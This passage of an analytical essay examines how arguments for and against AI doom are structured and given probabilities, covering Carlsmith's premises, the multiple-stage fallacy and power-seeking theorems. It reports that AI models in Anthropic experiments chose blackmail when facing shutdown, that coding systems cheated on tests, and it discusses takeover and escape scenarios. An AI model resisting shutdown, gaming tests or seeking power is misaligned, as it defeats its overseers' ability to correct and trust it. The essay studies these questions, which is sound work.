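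Some earlier studies led participants to favour a hypothesis by showing them evidence for it first. Dhami and colleagues describe one by Lehner and colleagues (2008) with 24 people, in which ACH reduced confirmation bias among those with no experience of intelligence analysis but not among those with experience, who were less biased to begin with. In another, nine groups of three students all used a version of ACH, and bias persisted in every group. It was stronger when the members began with similar beliefs. This suggests that an AI company or a sceptical research group could remain biased even if its members all filled in the same table, although the samples were tiny and these participants had little reason to want any particular answer. A later experiment, *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, found no evidence that ACH improves probability judgments.

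### Topics people care about

Cullen and Sharma's *Short report on initial polarization/argument visualization study* suggests that maps might help with political arguments because people are bad at extracting arguments from prose, and so may fall back on rules of thumb that are vulnerable to bias. This is plausible, although the experiments with tables and number lines gave mixed results on whether clearer information reduces political bias. The report is brief and describes initial research, so it can't settle the question.

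Recent experiments on political opinion have tried other approaches. Stagnaro and Amsalem tested the effect of giving people more facts about a divisive issue in *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization*. *DeliberationBench* (2026) covers 4,088 conversations between people and language models about 65 policy questions. Participants' opinions became more polarised on average, but the difference from a control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have been the cause.

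Neither experiment tested argument maps. A language model could draw a map for a reader who has no time to make one, but someone would still have to decide which objections to include. The map will differ depending on whether the reader asks the model for the strongest case for AI doom or the strongest case against it.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, offer a design that could test maps properly. The order in which a rational person receives information should not affect their final beliefs, so Little and Nunnari varied which party endorsed a real ballot proposition and when participants learned of the endorsement. If an early endorsement changes how people process the rest of the information, that suggests motivated reasoning and not just prior belief. Researchers could run the same experiment with half the participants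 reading the arguments in prose and half seeing them as a map. If maps restrain motivated reasoning, the timing of the endorsement should affect the map group less.

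## The search for a numbered argument for AI doom

To map an argument, you first have to settle its premises, and this was hard to do for AI doom. In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers asked on Twitter for a standard statement of the argument, preferably with explicit premises and a conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed him to lists of considerations. Chalmers replied that he could see many relevant points but "no clear central chain of reasoning", and eventually suggested a version himself.

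Jonathan Erhardt (2023), in *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, thought Chalmers and Yudkowsky had partly talked past each other. Chalmers wanted to know how the considerations fitted together, which a longer list would not show. In May 2023, Erhardt and Rob Bensinger of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) each published a numbered version of the argument.

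### Erhardt's version: counting possible goals

Erhardt's argument uses two technical terms. A utility function scores outcomes by how much a system wants them. Gradient descent is the usual way of training AI systems, in which developers repeatedly make small changes to a system's internal numbers to improve its output. The central part of his sixteen steps goes roughly like this:

1. Most possible utility functions are hostile to human values.
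2. If so, an unreliable process for picking one will most likely pick a hostile one.
3. Developers will use gradient descent to give AI systems their utility functions.
4. Gradient descent is an unreliable way to do this.
5. Therefore, developers will most likely give AI systems hostile utility functions.

He supports step 4 with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but people ended up with other goals that only tended to lead to having children. For instance, people enjoy sex but use contraception.

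Step 2 is the weakest, because an unreliable process need not be random. A poor darts player usually misses the bullseye but still hits the board far more often than the ceiling, even though the ceiling is much larger. *Counting arguments and AI* makes a similar objection to arguments that count possibilities. Nearly every possible string of words is nonsense, yet a phone's autocorrect does much better than chance. To repair step 2, Erhardt would need evidence about which goals training tends to produce, not just which goals are possible.

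Step 1 also needs work. Erhardt argues that because resources are limited, maximizing almost any goal takes resources away from others. But when two companies want the same building, their goals conflict and the loser usually survives. None of the sixteen steps mentions extinction. Erhardt warned that not all his arguments were deductively valid and asked readers for better formulations.

### Bensinger's version: three strong defaults

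Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, wrote about "STEM-level AGI", meaning AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as people do. By "early" systems he usually means those that developers build within five years of its invention. His "breakthroughs" are in global coordination or in alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals people intend. Slightly shortened, the argument is:

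1. As a strong default, such systems will want to kill everyone if they can, provided they understand their situation and don't value human survival for its own sake.
2. As a strong default, they won't value human survival for its own sake.
3. As a strong default, developers will make early systems capable enough to understand their situation and to kill everyone.
4. If breakthroughs are very unlikely to come first, then, given 1 to 3, early systems will very likely kill everyone.
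5. Breakthroughs are very unlikely to come first.
6. Therefore, early systems will very likely kill everyone.

The argument is valid, but premise 4 depends on an unstated calculation. Premises 1 to 3 all assume that no breakthrough comes first. If there is a 95% chance of no breakthrough, and each "strong default" has a 95% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that everything goes wrong in this way is about 81%. If each probability is 90%, the chance falls to about two-thirds, as in Leibniz's proof about the Piast, and few people would call that "very likely".

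Bensinger anticipated this objection. He says he could switch to a probabilistic argument, or stipulate that "strong default" means strong enough to make premise 4 true. But the stipulation would make the first three premises harder to defend.

Writing the premises down exposed some gaps. Chalmers had asked for standard defences of them, especially 1, 2 and 5. Bensinger collected dozens of links, but reported that MIRI had never written a canonical argument that such systems would be very powerful, and probably had no central argument for premise 5 either.

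Readers also criticized specific points. One objected to premise 1, arguing that a system would want to kill everyone only if it was confident it could replace all the human work that keeps it running. The same reader said premise 3 mixes two very different abilities, since a system could understand its situation long before it could kill anyone. Another asked whether reasoning "as well as people do" meant as well as an average person or as well as one of the best scientists alive. Bensinger tentatively suggested the top 5% of Americans with science doctorates.

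*The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, is a numbered argument whose conclusion could mean either that humans lose power or that they die out. In the discussion that followed, Dung could say that this ambiguity mattered only for his fourth premise, about whether AI systems will tend to seek power. Someone who expects AI systems to compromise with humans could accept that humans will lose power but reject the claim that they will die out.

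There is no sign that the numbered format changed Bensinger's own mind. His usual statement of the case, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, is a looser list of ten points that does not discuss "goals". He added goals to the numbered version because he thought Chalmers's readers differed from his own.

### Does the belief rest on many lines of evidence?

Bensinger called his argument artificial. He said that people come to expect AI doom by updating their probabilities on many lines of evidence, which vary from person to person, rather than from a crisp deduction.

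Suppose a detective starts with a 10% credence that the butler is guilty, then finds five independent clues, each twice as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. Her odds go from 1:9 to 32:9, or about 78%. If one clue turns out to be worthless, her credence drops only to 64%. In Bensinger's numbered argument, by contrast, refuting any one premise removes all the support for the conclusion. If Bensinger's belief in doom rests on several independent pieces of evidence, as the detective's belief does, the numbered version makes his case look more fragile than it is.

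But the detective's clues have to be independent. If all five came from one witness repeating herself, they would count as a single clue, and the credence would be 18%. Bensinger says many of his supporting arguments bear on several premises at once, so they may overlap a good deal. The speaker in *Will AI end everything* thinks a single argument, about bad AI agents taking control of the future, is the main reason people assign very high probabilities to catastrophe. If so, some of them have fewer independent lines of evidence than they think.

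Some of the evidence is also impossible for others to check. Bensinger quotes Nate Soares, who says he thinks alignment is difficult mainly because of his own experience working on it. That experience may be good evidence for Soares himself, but it comes from his years at MIRI, which also give him a stake in the answer.

Bensinger is probably right that a short deduction misdescribes the way many people reached this belief. Michael Nielsen (2023) had similar trouble writing an essay or paper on the subject, so in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* he used an imaginary interview based on his conversations with many people.

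This objection applies to deduction but not to being explicit. The detective could list her clues, say how strong each one is, and mark which ones came from the same witness. A believer in AI doom could do the same, or put a probability on each premise of an argument, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has done. Without a list like this, a believer whose favourite argument fails can always say that the others were more important.

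### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

In a 2021 paper, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reduced the case to two premises. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, quotes their version, which is essentially this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
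3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's future prospects. Strictly, the argument needs a further premise, that humanity is at risk if it can't control a system that could have any goals, but hardly anyone would dispute this. This version is fair to people who believe the argument, since Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne describe the worry in much the same way.

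Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. In premise 1 it means general intelligence, which covers every ability that matters, because only a system that outdoes people in all of them would escape their control. In premise 2 it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, even terrible ones.

The usual example is a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Müller and Cannon argue that if it outdoes humans in every domain, it also outdoes them in ethics, so it should realise that this is wrong and change its goal. Their own example is an AI whose goal is to win at the board game Go. Believers in AI risk readily imagine it robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or killing everyone to improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a system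 capable of those thoughts would never consider that killing everyone is bad.

Häggström replies that the paperclip AI could consider whether protecting ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips, but its only standard for comparing the two would be the number of paperclips. Switching goals would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep the goal it has. It would switch if, for example, a stronger AI threatened to destroy it unless it changed its goal and promised to make a huge number of paperclips in return.

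Häggström treats the Go player in the same way. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then the claim that killing everyone is bad is false whenever the number of wins stays the same. A more intelligent system is less likely to believe this claim, just as it is less likely to believe that the moon is made of cheese. He concludes that both premises need only instrumental intelligence.

This seems a good answer to the charge of ambiguity. A system that is extremely good at achieving its goals is hard to control whether or not it is wise. But Häggström assumes that the system has a fixed final goal, and he admits that this can make his reasoning circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the AI could not discover that something matters more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been just to make paperclips.

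He concedes that Müller and Cannon would win the argument if three disputed claims about morality were all true: there are objective moral facts, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that knows them will act on them. Even then, people might not be safe, because if morality requires maximizing pleasure, a superintelligent AI might replace humans with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

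Häggström doubts the three claims but gives them some probability. Since that probability is less than 100%, he says, some risk remains and the conclusion still stands. This is correct, but the conclusion is weak, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe is a risk. Häggström estimates the risk over the next hundred years at around 10%. He defends that figure in a book, and it does not follow from these two premises.

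### The sceptics' arguments, numbered

Sceptics about AI doom have mostly made their case in newspapers, blogs and interviews. Swoboda and colleagues turned three of their arguments into numbered premises.

The distraction argument begins with four alleged effects of talking about existential risk: more hype and investment, more policy influence for technology executives, corporate control of public discussion, and laws aimed at future systems. Its second premise is that the talk distracts from the harm AI does today if it has these effects. Swoboda and colleagues find the argument largely unsupported. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks, so politicians were not ignoring present harms.

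The first premise joins four effects, so it is false if any one of them is missing, even though a sceptic who worries only about the influence of executives doesn't need the other three. The numbered conclusion claims only that there is some distraction, without specifying how much, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some.

Their second reconstruction, the human frailty argument, starts from the premise that AI endangers human existence only through human failings. The later steps are that reducing these failings would reduce the danger, that people have good reasons to reduce them anyway, and that they need not spend much on studying superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues agree that fixing ordinary failings would prevent many serious risks. They reject the last step because people may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings are dangerous. They also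 see no reason why society can't both reduce human failings and study superintelligence.

According to the checkpoints argument, humanity would have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence. People could refuse to build it, keep control of the resources it needs, avoid a fully automated economy, deny it weapons or switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's version, the shortest, is that people should deal with a doomsday computer by not building one.

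Swoboda and colleagues expect little from the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence is built. By definition, it would far exceed humans at persuasion, planning and hacking, so it could get resources without permission and copy itself before anyone could switch it off. They find refusing to build it more promising, but doubt that developers would recognise the danger in time or cooperate. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for.

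That last point is good evidence about what companies will do. But the numbered conclusion is that humans have the *ability* to prevent disaster, and a company that declines to pause may still be able to pause. A sceptic who wants to reassure people needs the stronger claim that humans will use this ability, and the evidence about companies is relevant to that claim. The believers' argument had a similar problem with "could" and "will".

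### When a valid-looking chain fails

A chain of reasoning can look valid but fail because one of its steps holds only most of the time. *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* argues that *The Problem*, an essay setting out MIRI's case, makes this mistake. "Diagnostic dilution" is the critic's term for replacing a specific fact with a vaguer one, then drawing a conclusion that the specific fact would have ruled out.

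In one example, an argument fails because a premise covers most cases rather than all. Someone reasons that Bob, a vet, can probably prescribe the weight-loss drug Ozempic, because vets can prescribe medicines and most people who can prescribe medicines can prescribe Ozempic. But in a hypothetical town with 97 doctors and 3 vets, 97% of prescribers can prescribe Ozempic and none of the vets can. The conclusion would follow if all prescribers could prescribe it. Since only most can, Bob may be in the minority, and the reasoner has ignored the fact that he is a vet, which puts him there.

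The critic then gives what he admits is a caricature of MIRI's argument:

1. An AI system builds football stadiums by itself.
2. To do this it has to pursue goals, for example by dealing with unreliable suppliers and negotiating with planners.
3. Systems that pursue goals often try to eliminate threats.
4. Therefore, this system will probably try to eliminate threats.

Step 3 is about goal-directed systems in general, and step 4 is about a stadium builder. The critic says that someone who imagines the work in detail will find plenty of negotiating but no need to eliminate anyone. Erhardt's argument has much the same weakness, because he moves from the goals that developers train into a system to all possible goals.

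Defenders of MIRI made several replies. One defender said the critic had skipped the part of the essay about how bad developers are at giving AI systems the right goals, and that a system that wanted stadiums regardless of the law might threaten the mayor to get a permit. The same defender added that a stadium has a completion date, while a system that wanted to maximize a stadium's income forever would have much more reason to take over the economy. The critic answered that he had assumed only that the system builds stadiums, not that it wants anything in the way these replies require.

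The defender then tried again with mathematics. Suppose 99% of goal-directed systems would try to eliminate threats, but half of the AI systems that carry out long projects would not. AI systems that carry out long projects can then make up at most 2% of all goal-directed systems (0.01 / 0.5), because the harmless half must fit within the remaining 1%. So the vaguer description misleads badly only if these AI systems are a small and unusual group, and the defender thought they were typical.

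The calculation is right, but it doesn't settle the matter because nobody has said which systems the 99% refers to. If it refers to every possible goal-directed system, the ones developers will build could easily be a tiny, unusual subset. If it refers to the systems developers will build, MIRI needs evidence about those systems, which the general claim does not provide.

The critic says the gap could be filled if sufficiently intelligent systems learned the habits of goal-directed agents in general. He doubts this but mentions some evidence for it. In experiments by the AI company Anthropic, models told to put their goal above everything else fairly often chose blackmail when they faced being shut down. As evidence against it, he says that coding systems sometimes cheated on tests but, in his experience, never tried to talk users into setting easier tasks. This is one person's experience,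 and newer models have since replaced the ones he used.

### Parables instead of premises

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use parables and a story, several chapters long, about an AI that destroys humanity, but they don't number their premises. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, say the book comes closer than any other text to a canonical case for AI doom, but complain that it isn't filled with evidence for the claim in its title. They have a stake too, because they work at the AI company Mechanize and, as they note at the start, critics say their work will destroy the world.

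A harsher critique appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers take AI risk seriously. *Beware of non evidence based argumentation* says the book rests entirely on narrative, and that its parables add little because they come without evidence.

A parable can still make an unfamiliar idea easier to understand, but readers have to work out for themselves which premise it supports and whether AI resembles the story in the relevant way, as they did with the newspaper columnist's ants. In the story of an AI takeover, vivid details also make the outcome feel more likely, although each added detail makes that exact sequence of events less likely.

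A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay objected to counting only empirical evidence as an argument. The objection is partly fair, since nobody can observe an extinction in advance. But some of the book's claims are about how training shapes a system's preferences, and researchers can test those on existing systems.

Critics found a claim to attack even though the book's argument was in prose. Barnett and colleagues challenge the comparison between evolution and AI training, arguing that developers can adjust a system's internal numbers much more precisely than natural selection can adjust a brain. Erhardt uses the same comparison to argue that gradient descent is unreliable. Readers of the essay then disagreed about which claims the book's case depends on. If Yudkowsky and Soares had numbered their premises, those readers could have looked up the answer.

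## Carlsmith's six premises and the probability they yield

Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on the dangers of AI. He gave a credence for each of his six premises and multiplied the credences to get a probability of catastrophe. Bensinger and Erhardt numbered their premises but did not say how likely they thought each one was.

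His argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". The premises cover the period up to 2070, and each credence assumes that the premises before it are true:

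| Premise | Credence in 2021 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
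| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying is legitimate even though the premises are related, because each credence is conditional on the earlier ones.

Premises 3 and 5 lower the overall probability most. On premise 3, Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a system that never seeks power, but developers only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet. He expected ordinary testing to expose many of the systems that don't. On premise 5, he pointed out that a disaster causing a trillion dollars in damage would cost only about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina, which is far from the end of human control.

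These numbers are Carlsmith's own estimates from April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new credences for the premises, so readers can't tell exactly what changed. A stronger belief that APS systems were coming can't be the whole explanation, because certainty about premise 1 would have raised the total only to about 8% (0.051 / 0.65 ≈ 0.08). If he changed his credence in only one premise, it must have been 3 or 5, and he must have nearly doubled it. He may instead have changed several, or given more weight to dangers outside the argument.

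### Ten points in either direction

Suppose Carlsmith had been ten percentage points less confident in every premise, or ten points more confident, up to a maximum of 100%:

| Premise | Ten points lower | Carlsmith | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| 2 | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 4 | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| 5 | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 6 | 85% | 95% | 100% |
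| **Probability of catastrophe** | **1.6%** | **5.1%** | **12.7%** |

The highest total is nearly eight times the lowest. Moving every credence by just five points still gives a range from 3.0% to 8.4%.

Apart from the 100%, each number in the outer columns is hard to object to on its own. If 40% is a reasonable credence for premise 3, nobody has the evidence to show that 50% is not. An author who wants readers to worry can round every judgment up, and one who wants to reassure them can round every judgment down. Both can defend each choice, and neither has to be dishonest. A dispassionate observer, the kind Kunda's motivated reasoners try to persuade, would accept these credences after checking them one at a time. A critic can detect the bias only by comparing the numbers with someone else's and seeing that all six lean the same way.

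Carlsmith acknowledged that his estimate was unstable. When he tried low and high estimates for his premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He also warned that he had chosen to work on existential risk, and that he discussed it mostly with friends and colleagues who were heavily selected for being worried about it. But the ranges are in a footnote, and anyone who repeats the 5% figure can easily leave them out.

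Carlsmith's probabilities gave other people something specific to disagree with. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked reviewers for their own rough probabilities, on the grounds that even rough ones are better than words like "plausible". Two reviewers could agree that a catastrophe is plausible when one means 2% and the other 60%.

### The biases Carlsmith named

Carlsmith listed some ways in which multiplying premises can mislead. One is that people may not fully imagine the earlier premises coming true. Assessing premise 5, for example, requires picturing a world in which power-seeking AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Developers and governments in that world have made terrible mistakes, which is some evidence that they will make more. Someone who forgets this will give premise 5 too low a probability.

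Nate Soares of MIRI made a related point in his review, *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, which includes Carlsmith's replies. Soares thought few AI systems would be capable of a trillion dollars of damage but incapable of killing everyone. Carlsmith was sympathetic, and said he had been thinking about revising premise 5 to reflect a closer link between the two capabilities. Raising that premise's probability from 40% to 80% would double the total to about 10%. Carlsmith's reply is better evidence that formal presentation can affect an author than Leibniz's book about Poland, since he was considering changing a particular number for a stated reason. He didn't say in his May 2022 note whether this was why his estimate rose.

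The number of premises also biases the estimate, because people are often reluctant to give any claim a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90% will give an argument with ten premises at most a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), even if all ten are practically certain.

The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. Scientists might build APS systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or a company might release a dangerous system by accident. The product of the six credences leaves out such cases, so Carlsmith called it a lower bound and said he would probably add a percentage point or two.

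All of these would make his estimate too low. He also worried that it might be too high, because the whole story felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He tried to allow for this in his credences, but admitted it was difficult.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls the misuse of long chains of premises the multiple-stage fallacy. The wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with the 2016 Republican presidential nomination, which prediction markets in late March gave Donald Trump about a 75% chance of winning. To get a similar figure from two stages, a forecaster would have had to assign about 80% to Trump winning enough delegates and 90% to his then being nominated at the convention (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72). People who have read about overconfidence may be afraid to assign probabilities this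 high. If they use moderate ones and keep adding stages, they can make almost anything look impossible. According to the entry, a "motivated skeptic" will be tempted to list more stages.

Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5% estimate came mostly from the method of multiplying the probabilities of several steps. If people give each step about a 50% chance, a six-step argument yields 1/64, or about 1.6%, and a three-step argument yields 1/8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these.

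An appendix to the report contains a version with only three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (35%), and the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%, so halving the number of premises made almost no difference to the total. This is only weak evidence against Soares, because Carlsmith already knew his answer to the longer version and conceded that he had got used to thinking in terms of six premises. A proper test would randomly assign people the long or short version and compare their totals.

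Soares's own estimates are a small piece of evidence that splitting an argument into more premises lowers the final probability. He gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then went quickly through the six and gave them 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. The second result was lower, as he had predicted, by eight percentage points, even though he was on guard against the fallacy. However, he was only one person, choosing numbers off the cuff.

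The fallacy can't explain most of the gap between 5% and 77%, because both men used the same three premises. Soares's credence was about 1.3 times Carlsmith's for the first premise, 2.7 times for the second and almost five times for the third. They disagreed much more about whether humanity could contain dangerous systems than about whether anyone would build them by 2070. An outsider can see this quickly by comparing two short lists, which is an advantage of the format. But Soares said he was using his own, broader concept of dangerous AI instead of Carlsmith's APS systems, so the two were not rating exactly the same claims.

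Soares also showed how to get a frightening answer from moderate numbers. In his example, humanity survives until 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and researchers take alignment seriously and are competent at it. Giving these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% leaves humanity with only a 22.5% chance. Soares used these figures, which he didn't endorse, to show that whichever outcome has to satisfy every condition tends to look unlikely.

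Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three conditions. If it had a 50% chance of surviving whenever at least one was missing, its overall chance of survival would be about 61% (0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5). This is a good reply, and it also applies to arguments for doom. If catastrophe could happen without one of the listed conditions, multiplying by that condition's probability makes the total too low.

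### Short arguments can hide steps

Carlsmith's other answer was that an argument with few premises can mislead just as badly, because one premise may hide several conditions. His example was a prediction that, next New Year's Day, lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. This prediction requires several unlikely events, so a forecaster should multiply their probabilities. Carlsmith thought that every argument has a natural number of steps and that finding it takes a kind of taste. That may be true, but a motivated author's taste is likely to be biased.

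The two-premise argument that Cappelen and colleagues analyse is an example of what he had in mind. Its second premise, that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity, largely covers Carlsmith's premises 2 to 6, whose probabilities multiply to about 8%. A reader given only the short premise might offer 40% just to seem open-minded, without thinking separately about incentives, testing or how people would respond to early disasters. Combined with Carlsmith's 65% for premise 1, that gives a 26% chance of doom.

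The blog post *The Basic Case For Doom* uses four steps:

1. People will build superintelligent AI (50%).
2. It will pursue long-term goals (60%).
3. People won't be able to make its goals the ones they want (30%).
4. It will then kill everyone or do something similarly bad (70%).

The product of these credences is about 6%. Before giving them, the author asks readers whether any step seems ridiculous, and points out that 50% for each would also give about 6% (1/16). But a claim can deserve only 20% without being ridiculous, and four credences of 20% give less than 0.2%. Yudkowsky warned that sceptics can lower a total by adding stages. Believers can also keep the total high by stopping at four stages and treating 50% as the default credence for any claim that isn't absurd.

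The post also changes its time frame, giving the first step a 50% chance over the next decade but drawing a conclusion about the next few decades. If the first step had an 80% chance over the longer period, the total would rise to 10%. A commenter thought the first step had less than a 10% chance within a decade, which would bring the total below 1.3%. The commenter also thought that people could use a powerful AI to cause a catastrophe even if the AI had no goals of its own, a possibility that none of the four steps covers.

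Multiplying a handful of moderate probabilities often gives a result in this range, whatever the subject, so the post's 6% is not confirmation of Carlsmith's 5%.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out that listing many separate routes to disaster has the opposite effect. If ten independent routes each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). If the true chance of each is 1%, the combined chance should be under 10%, but few readers would notice that 5% was too high.

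### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues think there are four main ways humanity might avoid destruction, which they call survival stories. They compare the stories to slices of Swiss cheese stacked so that one slice covers the holes in another. They argue that ruling out a significant risk would require unreasonable confidence in the stories.

The arithmetic favors optimists because doom requires all four stories to fail, just as it requires every premise to hold in Carlsmith's argument. Giving each story an even chance of failing therefore puts the probability of doom at only about 6%. Soares's complaint about moderate numbers applies here too.

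The answer changes if the stories tend to fail together. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be slow or fast, and each story has a 20% chance of failing if it is slow and an 80% chance if it is fast. Each story still has a 50% chance of failing overall, but the chance that all four fail is about 21% (0.5 × 0.2⁴ + 0.5 × 0.8⁴), more than three times what it would be if they failed independently.

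Cappelen and colleagues tell readers to judge each story on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. In this example, a reader who did so would give the four failures probabilities of 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%, because each failure is evidence that progress is fast. A reader who answers 50% each time has forgotten to update, which is the first bias on Carlsmith's list. In a related criticism, Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that, for someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another, the relationships between the layers make doom more likely than it first seems.

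In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), Dung argued that arguments like Carlsmith's give only a lower bound, because they may miss a way for humanity to be destroyed. He also argued that the survival-story method gives only an upper bound, and he suggested combining the two methods. If the lower bound turns out higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

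For example, someone who accepted Carlsmith's 2022 figure and gave each survival story an even chance would have a lower bound above 10% and an upper bound of about 6%. The definitions don't match exactly, because Carlsmith would count some losses of control that Cappelen and colleagues leave out, but the conflict should still make this person reconsider. The check won't detect bias in someone who has skewed every credence in the same direction, because both bounds would move together.

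Cappelen and colleagues defend their upper bound by comparing their method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party from a list of the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The friend might have some other reason, but that is fairly unlikely. The comparison is less reassuring than they suggest, because it relies on people's long experience of friends missing parties, and nobody has any experience of a civilisation dealing with superintelligent AI.

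### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a careful calculation may rest on a mistaken framework. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. "Sound" is used more loosely here than in logic, to mean that the theory, the model and the calculations are all good enough. It can't mean that all six of Carlsmith's premises are true, because then the catastrophe would be certain.

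If the catastrophe happens, either the argument was sound or it was not. These cases can't overlap, so their probabilities add up:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. A report that estimates a risk gives only P(X|A), but readers want to know P(X).

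Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the second part of the formula is one in a million (0.001 × 0.001). The total risk is then about a thousand times higher than the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. They applied this reasoning to claims that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could not destroy the Earth.

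They note that the correction hardly matters when the original estimate is moderate, since it might only change 10% to 10.001%. That is true if a flaw is very unlikely, but an argument about superintelligence deserves much less trust. Suppose a reader has 70% confidence in Carlsmith's framework and thinks the chance of catastrophe would be 1% if the framework is wrong. Carlsmith's 5% estimate then becomes 3.8% (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.3). If the reader uses 20% instead of 1%, the corrected estimate is 9.5%. The reader can't use Carlsmith's six premises to choose between 1% and 20%, because the choice depends on what to believe if his framework fails.

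The correction usually lowers very high estimates. For example, someone might have 70% confidence in Soares's reasoning and think catastrophe has a 5% chance if that reasoning is wrong. The 77% estimate would then fall to about 55% (0.77 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3).

Applying the formula to Carlsmith's 5% could count his general doubts twice, because he had already tried to include them in the six credences. A biased author can also misuse the formula, since P(A) is one more credence to choose and people tend to trust their own arguments.

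Outside evidence can help estimate how often some kinds of error occur. Ord and colleagues cite a model estimating that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also calculate that hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although patients' lives may depend on the correct dose. These figures give a rough idea of how often careful people make mistakes in familiar work, but they probably understate the chance of a flaw in an argument about AI systems that nobody has built.

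## Theorems about power-seeking and the authority of mathematics

Two of Carlsmith's premises rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that power is useful for almost any goal. The premises are that it is much harder to build AI systems that won't seek power than ones that will, and that some deployed systems will seek it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that informal arguments for the thesis failed to persuade sceptics, so a growing number of researchers tried to prove it mathematically. The best-known result comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021).

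### What the theorem proves

The theorem concerns Markov decision processes, simple models in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a policy specifies which move the agent makes in each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with three doors, each leading to a different end state (A, B or C) where it stays for good. Assume that it cares only about where it ends up. If the rewards for the four end states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutting down is best only a quarter of the time. With 99 doors, it would be best 1% of the time.

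This agent usually avoids shutdown because there is one way to be off and three ways to be on, not because anyone gave it a wish to survive.

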